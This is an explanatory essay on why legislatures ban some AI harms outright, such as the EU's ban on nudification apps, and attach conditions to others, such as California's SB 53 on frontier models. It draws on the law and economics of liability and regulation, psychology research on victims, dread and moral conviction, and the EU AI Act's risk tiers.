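# Why some AI harms are banned outright and others are regulated by conditions

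## Bans, licences, disclosure and liability, and why a legislature might choose each

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) ban a product or use outright. Others allow it but require the developer to test the system, build in safeguards, publish a safety plan or report accidents to the government. Some of the harms that could kill the most people fall under the second kind of law.

The European Union has the clearest recent example of a ban. Since 2 December 2026 its general law on AI, the AI Act, has forbidden anyone to sell or use systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and individuals can go to court to enforce the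 rule. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said there that it "is not nearly enough" to remove such images afterwards or to be transparent about them.

California mainly requires transparency from companies whose AI models might help to kill many people. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier models (the most capable general AI models). Developers must publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). If they meet these duties, they may keep building and selling their models. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than US$1 billion in property, according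 to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

The EU drew a similar line within a single statute. The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems subject to conditions, and the regulation that added the nudification ban also postponed the duties on those systems (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

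Mass killing is still murder in California, whether or not a computer is involved. The two laws differ in how they treat the tools. The EU law keeps one kind of tool off the market, while California's allows another kind to be sold and requires documents from its maker. The reasons for this difference are less obvious than they seem, partly because "ban" and "regulation" each cover several different instruments.

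### What each instrument does

A ban forbids an activity or product whatever precautions anyone takes. It applies before any harm occurs, and the authorities have to prove only that the defendant did the forbidden thing. They don't need to find a victim or show carelessness. If the banned thing turns out to be mostly useful, careful users lose it along with careless ones, and the loss is hard to see because nobody counts what people did not build. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, raised a version of this worry in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), while the EU was still debating the nudification ban. It said a ban could apply to providers of open-source systems, which anyone can download and alter, even if those providers had taken reasonable precautions and someone else had misused the system.

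Many rules called bans are conditional prohibitions, which apply only when some condition holds. The nudification rule is partly one of these. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A general image generator with good filters therefore stays legal, and any dispute about it would be over whether the filters are adequate. A conditional obligation, which allows an activity as long as the operator meets stated duties, has much the same effect. The wording still matters because it determines what the law presumes about a product that nobody has yet examined.

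Under a licensing system, an authority must give permission before an activity begins. The burden of proof is on the applicant, who usually has to show that the activity is safe enough. Officials can mistakenly refuse a harmless applicant or approve a dangerous one, and every applicant faces fees and delay.

A disclosure duty obliges someone to publish or report information without changing the activity itself. To prove a violation, the authorities need to show only that a document is missing or false. Asking for too little could do much more harm than the extra paperwork from asking for too much, because a company can comply fully by accurately describing an inadequate plan. SB 53 goes slightly beyond pure disclosure. According to the digest of the bill at CalMatters, large developers must "write, implement" and publish a framework, so a company must follow its own plan, though it has considerable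 control over what the plan contains. The legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency", according to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, so it leaves everyone free to act in the meantime. *Liability for accidents* (2008), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, compares its two main forms. Under strict liability, the person who caused the harm always pays, and a court needs to observe only the harm and its cause. Under the negligence rule, that person pays only if they took less than "due care", so the court must also work out how much care was due and how much the defendant took. Courts sometimes get this wrong, and fear of a mistaken finding can lead careful people to spend too much on precautions.

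Legislatures can aim any of these instruments at what a person does with a system (a use-based rule) or at what the system can do (a capability-based rule). The nudification ban is close to a use-based rule. SB 53 leans towards a capability-based rule because it uses training compute as a proxy for capability. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

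### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that whether a society should regulate in advance or make people pay for harm afterwards depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it, whether victims would sue, and what the system costs to run.

A firm tends to know its own plant or product better than an official does. This usually favours liability, which lets the firm choose its precautions and makes it pay for any resulting harm. A regulator has the advantage when the relevant facts are general, such as how toxic a chemical is, because one agency can study them once for everyone.

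The next two determinants cut the other way, and Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows how in a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm with assets *y* cannot pay more than *y*, and it pays nothing unless someone sues, which happens with probability *q*. Under strict liability it therefore minimises

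*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

Suppose a company has $100 million in assets, could cause $10 billion of harm, and has an even chance of being sued for it. The company will behave as though the harm were $50 million, or 0.5% of the true figure.

Lawyers call a party that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment proof", and even a large firm can be judgment proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that should not have been built. Raising damages does not solve this problem. If a firm escapes suit half the time, a court can restore its incentive to take care by doubling the award, but only if the firm has the money to pay it.

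Regulation avoids both problems because the firm must comply whether or not anyone sues. In the model, however, the regulator cannot tell one firm's *h* from another's, so it has to set a single standard suited to the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Regulation therefore does better than liability when suits are unlikely, when firms' assets are small relative to the possible harm, or when firms are much alike. Often the best policy is to use both and set the standard somewhat lower than regulation alone would need, because the threat of a suit leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. If that threat is weak enough, though, liability adds nothing to regulation.

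Liability has an advantage in administrative costs because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. But it is expensive when used. Shavell's 2008 survey reports estimates that legal and related costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Several of these factors apply to pollution. Dewees (1992), in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation*, lists what a victim must prove in court: that they suffered actual harm, that a specific pollutant caused it, that the defendant discharges that type of pollutant, and that this particular pollution came from the defendant. If a factory raises the lung cancer rate in a town by a third, only about one case in four is due to the factory. No single patient can show that the factory "more likely than not" caused their illness, so under the traditional rule nobody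 recovers anything. Dewees concludes that Shavell's framework supports relying mainly on regulation for such harms.

A catastrophe that a frontier model helped to cause would look worse still on most of these counts. The damage could exceed any company's assets, many of the victims would be dead, and the developer's part in the harm would depend on a criminal's free choice. A woman whose classmate has run her photograph through an undressing app at least knows that something happened to her, and an ordinary company could pay the sum at stake, although the app's maker may be anonymous or abroad. On Shavell's reasoning, the case for acting in advance is if anything stronger for the catastrophic risk.

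But a legislature that acts in advance can impose either a safety standard or a ban, and the four determinants do not show which to choose. Another part of Shavell's analysis helps more. A firm can reduce risk by taking more care or by doing less of the activity, and the negligence rule controls only the care. A firm that has taken due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the activity, and the excess matters more when the remaining expected harm is larger. A safety standard on its own has the same problem. A ban is the crudest solution because it stops the activity altogether, and it makes most sense where even careful conduct leaves more expected harm than the activity is worth.

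Shavell thought that the choices societies actually make between liability and regulation are, "when broadly viewed, socially rational". He was describing what societies do as well as giving advice, and he based the claim on a match between the features of whole classes of activity and the rules that govern them. A particular legislature could still have chosen a ban for some other reason.

### Harms that the law refuses to price

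Another classic of the field, Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), does deal with outright bans. It starts from the idea of an entitlement. When two people's interests conflict, the law must decide who prevails and then how to protect the winner. Krier and Schwab, in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, call the article perhaps the best-known work to grow out of the economist Ronald Coase's writing on bargaining and its costs.

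A property rule lets others take an entitlement only by buying it at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule lets them take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay a price the state sets. An inalienability rule bars the holder from transferring the entitlement even to a willing buyer, or allows it only under certain conditions.

Property rules respect what people want, but Calabresi and Melamed argue that they can't cover every case because bargaining often costs too much. Under a property rule, drivers would have to find every pedestrian they might hit and buy the right to injure them in advance. Societies instead let people drive and make them pay for injuries afterwards.

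A state might go further and forbid a deal that both sides want because the deal harms third parties. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and there may be so many of them that no buyer would ever pay the full cost. Working out the price is then a waste of effort, and the state may as well bar the sale. Other harms to third parties have no price that people would accept as objective. Calabresi and Melamed call these "moralisms", and their examples are the distress people feel when others sell themselves into slavery or sell a kidney. Since no official can put a figure on that distress, the state cannot charge for it and can only ignore it or, if it seems great enough, forbid the transaction.

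Calabresi and Melamed count moral disgust, the feeling that an act is repellent and wrong in itself apart from its measured consequences, as a cost. This kind of cost pushes the law towards all-or-nothing rules. A flat ban on something that disgusts people is therefore not, by itself, evidence that lawmakers stopped weighing costs.

Calabresi and Melamed also give paternalism as a ground for bans, as when the law stops minors from making choices that it leaves to adults. They warn, however, that every ban on a transaction makes some people richer and others poorer. A ban on selling babies, for example, hurts those who could have sold one and benefits those who get one free by other means. A group's gain may or may not have been the motive for a ban, but they think it is reason enough to be wary when a legislature gives only high-minded grounds.

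The EU's nudification rule mixes these categories. For adults it works somewhat like a property rule, because consent makes the image lawful. For children it is a rule of inalienability, because no consent counts. Mass death does not fit any of the categories well, because nobody can buy consent from victims who cannot yet be identified, and money paid afterwards cannot compensate the dead. The polluter example suggests barring an activity if its harms clearly outweigh its benefits, but with a general-purpose model, most of the argument is about whether they do.

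### A worked example

A small invented example shows how the answer depends on the numbers. Suppose each legitimate use of some tool is worth 100 and each harmful use costs 1,000. A licence costs 10 per use, counting everyone who applies. It stops 90% of harmful uses and wrongly refuses 10% of legitimate ones. A ban stops everything and costs nothing to enforce. The net value per use is then:

| Share of uses that are harmful | Free use | Licence | Ban |
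|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 | 76.2 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 61 | 0 |
| 50% | −450 | −15 | 0 |

In the middle row, 90 of every 100 uses are legitimate and ten are harmful. If use is unrestricted, the legitimate uses bring in 9,000 and the harmful ones cost 10,000, a loss of 10 per use. If a licence is required, 81 legitimate uses and one harmful use go ahead. The legitimate uses bring in 8,100, the harmful one costs 1,000, and the applications cost another 1,000, which leaves 6,100, or 61 for each of the original 100 uses.

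Free use is best until about 2.2% of uses are harmful, the licence is best from there to about 42%, and the ban is best above that. An app whose only function is to undress people in photographs would be near the bottom of the table, and a general-purpose model near the top.

The size of the harm also matters. If 2% of uses are harmful, a ban is better than a licence once the harm from each of those uses exceeds 39,100. If only one use in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold is about 8 million. By this calculation, a large enough catastrophe justifies a ban even when nearly all uses are benign, which makes the actual pattern of laws look odder.

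That result depends on nobody evading the ban. Suppose that 10% of harmful users ignore the ban, the same share that gets past the licence, while all legitimate users obey. At a harmful share of 50%, the ban is now worth −50, against −15 for the licence, and it is the better rule only when more than about 89% of uses are harmful. The amount of harm each use does no longer affects the comparison, because both rules let the same number of harmful uses through. Under these assumptions, even a very large harm favours a ban over a licence only to the extent that the ban stops more of it. A ban might stop more because officials enforcing it do not have to tell good users from bad ones, but it also gives users a reason to hide. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU on 3 December 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still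 online* (2026). That was only one day after the ban took effect, so this shows little about how the ban will work in the end.

The example leaves out rights. It treats one victim's loss of 1,000 as a fair exchange for ten other people's gains of 100, but many people would say that a woman's claim not to have strangers undress her does not weaken as the app becomes more popular. The example also ignores whether a harm can be reversed. An average per use is a sensible guide when there are many uses and the state can correct its rule as it learns. A legislature can repeal a mistaken ban after some lost years, but it cannot undo a pandemic. Finally, the example assumes that the harmful share is known. One can make a fair guess for an undressing app from what the app is for, but there is no count to go on for a catastrophe that has not yet happened, and people whose estimates differ by a factor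 of a thousand will disagree about the rule.

### Five explanations

There are five main possible explanations for why legislatures ban some AI harms and attach conditions to others, and more than one could be true of the same law.

1. The balance of benefit and harm: lawmakers ban things that have little legitimate use and attach conditions to things that have a lot. An undressing app offers almost nothing to set against its harm, while the model that might help a terrorist also writes software and answers medical questions.

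2. Public psychology: voters and lawmakers react most strongly to harms that come readily to mind (salience), to victims whom they can name or picture, and to acts that disgust them. Deaths in a forecast have none of these features, so they produce concern without the demand for a ban.

3. Who bears the cost, and how well organised they are: a ban passes easily when it falls on small or disreputable businesses with few friends in the legislature. Large companies with lobbyists, and with customers who depend on them, can bargain a ban down to duties they can live with.

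4. Existing law and constitutional limits: a ban is a short step when the law already forbids the underlying conduct without AI, and a long one when no such legal antecedent exists. Constitutions also rule out some options, for instance by protecting speech or by reserving a subject to another level of government.

5. Whether lawmakers can define the forbidden thing and officials can detect it: a ban needs a line that a court can apply and breaches that someone will notice. Where the danger is an ability that nobody can yet measure well, tests and reports may be all that a legislature knows how to write down.

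## What experiments show about victims, moral conviction and support for bans

Psychologists have tested most parts of the public-psychology explanation, but usually one at a time and rarely using anything like an AI law. The evidence on victims is the oldest and has changed the most. Experiments in the 2000s found that people give more money to a particular victim than to an unspecified one, but later, larger studies found no difference. However, the results of experiments on bills that include a victim's name and story still largely match the explanation's predictions.

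### Donations to particular victims

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of one known person stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, but most of this feeling disappears when the death is a statistic. His idea is hard to test because a name or a photograph also gives information about the victim. Someone who gives to a hungry girl in a picture may be responding to her age or her face, and might give just as much to any girl who fitted the description.

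Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, dealt with this by identifying recipients only by number. Each student received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money on the draw of a card. Those who kept theirs could share it with someone who had lost. Some drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Across 76 students, the average gift was $3.42 when the recipient had already been drawn and $2.12 otherwise, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

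Researchers then approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, paid them $5 for a survey, and gave them a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four families and stated either that the charity had already chosen one of them for a new house or that it would do so later. People donated $2.93 on average in the first case and $2.33 in the second. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

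Photographs seemed to have a larger effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) asked 121 people at a Pennsylvania university to give part of a $5 payment to Save the Children. Those who saw a little girl's picture and read a short description of her gave an average of $2.83, while those who read figures about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about this bias. Among them, gifts to the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26. If lawmakers react in the same way, telling them that they neglect statistical deaths might only reduce their concern for the victims they can see.

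In a 2005 study, Kogut and Ritov asked students at the Hebrew University to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. They showed some students the name and picture of each child. Students gave the most to a single identified child, and identifying all eight did not have the same effect.

These findings have not held up well. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated the sick-children experiment online with 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 passed checks set in advance. The combination of a victim being single and identified accounted for about 6% of the variation in what people would give in Kogut and Ritov's data, but essentially none in the repeat. The hypothetical gift was capped at $5, which many people reached, so the test may have missed a small effect. It did still detect that people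 offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American.

Maier and colleagues also found no effect when they repeated the little-girl experiment. They estimated that identifiability accounted for 0.0% of the variation, with an upper limit of 0.3%, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The original figure was 6%. They also re-examined a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 earlier effects, which had found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation was 0.002.

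Neither team repeated the 2003 experiments, in which the victim had already been determined but not identified. Those experiments were also small, and anecdotes about children in wells cannot make up for the missing evidence. On average, attaching a name or face to a victim probably has little effect on how much strangers donate.

### Bills that carry a victim's name

Donations are an imperfect measure of support for legislation. Several researchers have studied laws directly, and American politics offers many examples, such as Megan's Law on sex-offender registers and the Brady Act on handgun sales.

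Reed and colleagues (2026), in *The power of victim narrative*, ran three experiments in which people read a proposed bill, with or without a victim's name and story, and voted on it. *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), a press release from Reed's university, UTEP, reports a total of more than 670 participants, a mixture of undergraduates and adults recruited online. In the first two experiments, people were significantly more likely to approve the bill when it came with the name and story. The third experiment varied the two separately and found that the story raised support but the name alone did not.

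The reason the story worked is less clear. In the second experiment, sympathy for the victim statistically accounted for the effect. In the third, the story raised both sympathy and support, but sympathy did not explain the rise in support. The press release presents sympathy as the main cause, a stronger claim than the three experiments together support.

A larger survey produced similar results, with more exceptions. Socia (2022), in *Driving Public Support*, showed 1,000 American adults a proposal for tough new penalties for using a hand-held phone while driving. One version cited recent high-profile accidents. Eight others named the law after a pedestrian killed by a driver who was checking email, and differed in the victim's race, sex and age. Socia avoided sex crimes and kidnapping because people already support almost any law against them.

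The odds of strong support were 1.61 times as high for a named law as for an unnamed one, or roughly 51% against 39% if the groups were of equal size. Individually, only three of the eight named versions did significantly better than the unnamed law: those named after a Black woman, a Black girl and a Black boy. A law named after a white woman had the least support of the eight, contrary to what most criminologists would have predicted. Socia ran the survey in August 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, and suspects that the protests explain the pattern. Laws named after children drew no more support than those named after adults. How much naming a law after a victim increases support therefore seems to depend on who the victim is and what else is in the news.

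Legislators clearly believe that naming a bill after a victim helps it pass. In *What's in a Name?*, Fanarraga (2020) collected all 47 federal laws she could find from 1990 to 2019 that were named after someone who had suffered the harm the law addressed. In 26 cases, Congress had earlier failed to pass the same or a very similar bill without the name. In three, the first version of the bill predated the tragedy. Members of Congress had been trying to regulate online pharmacies since 1999, two years before Ryan Haight, 18, died of an overdose of painkillers he had bought online. The law named after him passed in 2008.

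Fanarraga studied only laws that passed, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a victim gets a stalled bill through. Sponsors often reintroduce failed bills, with or without a new title, and some of those would have passed eventually anyway. Four bills bearing Haight's name came before the version that became law. These laws were also not especially hasty. On average, the first bill to mention the victim came nearly five years after the event, and Congress then took 286 days to pass the final version, compared with 213 days for laws in general.

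A sympathetic victim can help a law pass without determining what kind of law it is. Only some of the victim-inspired laws on Fanarraga's list are bans. About 30% of the laws created or raised criminal penalties, while others updated safety standards, secured compensation for victims or funded medical research. A law named after two teenagers whose drinks had been spiked put GHB, a drug that had had medical uses, into the most restricted legal class. The Haight Act set conditions on online sales of controlled drugs, requiring a valid prescription and making online pharmacies register and report.

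### How both sets of results can be right

Unlike donors, people who approve a bill in a survey give up nothing, so a feeling too mild to prompt a donation may be enough to change their answer. Charities ask people to relieve someone's suffering, whereas a bill is usually meant to prevent the next case and often to punish somebody. A story about a pedestrian's death also gives people a driver to blame, and Small and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people were angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished more because of it.

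A story also contains information that a name lacks. Readers learn from it how the harm happens, that it has happened at least once, and roughly what the law would have prevented. Someone who had never thought about the problem could reasonably become more willing to legislate after reading it, without any bias. This fits Reed's third experiment, where the name alone made no difference.

The fit isn't perfect, because the little girl in the Save the Children letter came with a short description as well as a picture, and her effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated. The experiments on bills were larger than the donation experiments that later failed, but they were still modest. Reed's averaged a little over 220 people each, and only about one in nine of the 1,000 people in Socia's saw the unnamed law. Until someone repeats them with several thousand people, it is only a reasonable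 guess that stories have a moderate effect on support for a bill.

Victims and their families can also influence legislation by campaigning for it, regardless of how voters feel. Fanarraga found that about 71% of the victims in her sample, or their families, had done so. John Walsh, whose six-year-old son Adam was murdered, founded a national centre for missing children and presented a television programme about fugitives, and two federal laws carry his son's name. Nobody yet knows who might die in a future pandemic, so those people have no families campaigning for them. This difference is at least as much a matter of who is organised, the third explanation on the list, as of psychology.

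### How a risk comes to seem urgent

Victims are not the only thing that can make a risk salient. The standard account of how a risk comes to dominate public debate is *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It starts from a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind.

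When an event gets heavy coverage, the risk begins to seem common. Most people know little about it firsthand, so they treat other people's concern as evidence and become concerned themselves. Those who still have doubts notice that voicing them looks callous, so they keep quiet or join in. Each new expression of alarm makes the examples easier to recall, which produces more alarm. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start or steer this process, including activists, journalists, companies and officials. Politicians come in towards the end, when opposing action would hurt them more than supporting it.

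Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a buried chemical dump. Residents' fears became national news in 1978, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went well beyond the evidence of harm. Congress responded in 1980 with the Superfund law rather than a ban. The law pays for cleaning up toxic sites and makes polluters liable for the cost.

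Kuran and Sunstein built their argument from theory and case histories. It is persuasive about how a panic could unfold but weak on how often this happens, because a cascade is easy to recognise afterwards and hard to tell from a justified alarm at the time. Applied to AI, the argument suggests that harms with a steady supply of new examples raise alarm more easily. There is a new story each time pupils at a school pass round fake nude pictures of a classmate, whereas a catastrophe that has not happened can be illustrated only with forecasts, laboratory tests and films.

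Research on dread points in the other direction. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic, who later worked on the donation experiments, reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. "Dread risk" combines dread with lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

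Dread mattered most for policy, as laypeople wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. Experts' judgments followed expected deaths per year much more closely. In rankings of 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

A rogue AI system or an AI-designed pathogen would presumably score high on nearly every item in both dimensions. An undressing app would not, because although it is cruel and humiliating, it kills few people and anyone can understand what it does. If dread decided these things, legislatures would be toughest on the most capable models. But vivid and frequent examples increase support for action on the app, while dread increases support for action on the catastrophe, so public psychology doesn't yield a single prediction unless we also know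 what has been on the news. Dread may also lead to strict conditions instead of a ban, as with nuclear power stations, which the United States licenses.

### Moral conviction and the wish to forbid

People can think something is wrong without wanting it outlawed. *Moral absolutism drives support for bans* (2025) reports nine studies on why American conservatives are more likely than liberals to want to ban practices that both groups consider equally immoral. It attributes the difference to conservatives leaning towards moral absolutism, roughly the view that moral rules hold for everyone whatever the circumstances, and liberals leaning towards relativism.

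The evidence ranges from posts on X to survey data covering 59 countries and 30 years. Moral absolutists were more likely to want a ban on whatever they thought immoral, even after the researchers controlled for how extreme people's politics were and how strongly they felt about the issue. In the last two studies, the researchers exposed people to relativist ideas, and both liberals and conservatives became less supportive of banning practices they opposed. These two studies matter most here because the researchers changed people's outlook and measured the effect on support for bans, whereas a correlation might reflect some other difference between absolutists and relativists.

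These studies concern politicised practices such as abortion, and they measure how much people support a ban. They can't distinguish people who want the practice left alone from people who want it tightly regulated, because both could score low.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies of whether people see AI as a moral issue. The first measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to a co-author's summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the study covered 69,890 headlines, and AI attracted about as much moral language as genetically modified food and vaccines, or slightly more. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

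In the next studies, representative samples of Americans gave their views on particular uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would stay opposed even if the technology proved safe and beneficial (consequence-insensitive opposition). They also tended to say that the amount of use made no difference and that the use would be wrong everywhere.

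Even if most opponents of a use reject it regardless of its risks and benefits, these absolute opponents can be a small share of the public. If only 6% of people oppose a use, absolute opponents might be 4% of the public, whereas if 44% oppose it, they are at least 22%. In an earlier version of the same paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use studied. A legislature that wanted to please its voters would therefore find many absolute opponents of some uses and almost none of others.

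The researchers also invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and some after 573, for a task in which using AI would help them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used it 42% less. These attitudes therefore predicted behavior, but a person can refuse to use a tool without wanting to stop others from using it.

People with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms, such as errors or lost jobs. If legislators do the same, the reasons they give in parliamentary debates will be a poor guide to what moved them. In a summary, the co-author suggests without good grounds that someone whose objections keep collapsing under scrutiny is probably feeling and not thinking. A woman who holds that nobody may make sexual images of her without her consent will also say that the app's benefits are irrelevant, and she has a good reason. Others may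 keep objecting because they don't believe an AI companion could be as harmless as the survey asks them to imagine.

People who object to AI at work appear to be more open to evidence. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School distinguish objections to how well AI performs, which should fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which should not (abstract in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, 2026). They asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, people accepted automation in about 30% of occupations as things stand, and in 58% when told to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a human. They permanently ruled out automation on principle for only a narrow group of jobs.

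### Which qualities make a use of AI unacceptable

*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture. In the study, 589 Americans each assessed 12 items from a list of 100 things that people or organisations might do with AI, or to it. They ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and later rated how acceptable it was on a seven-point scale.

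The five qualities alone predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses. To test this, the researchers predicted the acceptability of each use with a formula fitted to the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Weighing good against bad therefore accounts for much of how people judge these uses, as the balance explanation suggests, but people also mark a use down for being dishonest or unnatural.

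The headline figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory. It is based on averages over about 70 people per use, which hide most individual disagreement. The same people also gave both sets of ratings, and someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues recalculated the qualities in the 2025 version so that supporters and opponents of each use counted equally. The share explained fell to 46.6%, which is still substantial.

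A romantic relationship with a robot was the use most often called "unnatural", at 97%. The least acceptable use on the list, however, was letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which scored 1.31 out of 7. Nearly everyone called it risky and hardly anyone saw a benefit. The public can therefore reject a purely hypothetical mass killing even when it has no identifiable victim. That judgment may have been easy because the question named a specific act with no obvious upside, whereas "release a very capable general model" is not specific and does have benefits.

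### Disgust is a different thing

None of these studies of AI measured disgust. De Mello and colleagues measured whether people's opposition had the features of a moral conviction. Eriksson and colleagues asked whether a use was unnatural, which may be related to disgust, and whether it was acceptable, which is not the same as legal. Friis and Riley use "repugnance" much as economists do, for an objection that a better product would not remove, and a person can hold such an objection calmly.

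The closest direct test concerns food. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Scott, Inbar and Rozin found that 64% of their American sample opposed genetic modification, and that 71% of those opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were the most disgusted by the thought of eating genetically modified food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for how people weighed the risks and benefits. In a reply, *What lies beneath?* (2017), Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman asked whether the emotion was really disgust or fear. People are not very good at telling the two apart in a questionnaire, and in everyday English they also use "disgusting" to express moral anger.

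The difference matters because disgust and other moral convictions predict support for different laws. Someone disgusted by sexual deepfakes would want them banned even when the person shown has agreed, while someone who objects only to the violation of consent would accept a law that makes consent a defence, as the EU's rule does for adults. Disgust also predicts support for bans on things with no obvious victim, such as robot lovers. Whether disgust is ever a reliable guide to right and wrong is a separate question, which was central to the argument over human cloning.

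### Nobody has offered legislators the choice

All these studies measure what members of the public feel, give or approve. Committees, lobbyists, lawyers and party discipline may greatly weaken the influence of public feeling on a statute. Politicians may also be no more level-headed than anyone else. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer and colleagues, 2018) tested how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel made decisions, and found them at least as prone to common errors as other citizens. For example, they were more likely to stick to failing plans, and they were swayed by how a choice was worded. But the tasks did not involve sympathetic victims or disgusting products.

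The more serious gap is that none of these experiments tested whether people preferred a ban to a licence, a disclosure duty or a right to sue. Reed's participants could approve a bill or reject it, Socia's could support it more or less strongly, and the nine studies of absolutism were about bans. The results can suggest why a harm gets a law at all, but they provide very little evidence about why it gets one kind of law and not another.

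A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could describe an AI harm to legislators or their staff, keep the expected damage the same, and randomly vary whether the description includes a victim's story, a forecast or a repellent detail. They would then ask which legal instrument should apply, such as a ban or conditions on use. They would also need to vary how useful the technology is. Victims' stories usually involve products that few people defend, so we cannot separate the effects of the two by studying existing laws.

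## The EU's original list of banned AI practices

The EU's AI Act banned eight practices, and in several cases it left a closely related practice legal under conditions. These pairs are useful for comparing bans with conditional rules because the legislature, the period and the legal system were the same for both.

### Four tiers of risk

The Act has four tiers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The first covers banned practices, whose risk to fundamental rights and Union values the Act treats as unacceptable. In the second, companies may sell systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights if they meet certain requirements. The third carries only transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. The Act leaves nearly everything else unregulated,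 though companies may sign voluntary codes.

The high-risk tier covers products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, and uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026).

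*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) sets out the steps the Act requires. The provider must identify the risks and estimate how likely they are, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then carries out a "conformity assessment" to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, registers the system in an EU database and signs a declaration. After launch, whoever uses the system must monitor it and report serious incidents. If the system changes substantially, the provider must repeat the assessment.

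These conditions are somewhat vague. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. In aviation, by contrast, a flight-control function may fail no more than once in a billion hours, as Levy and Perl note in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). They also cite a legal scholar's argument that providers largely certify themselves. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the technical detail in 2025 but ran late, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

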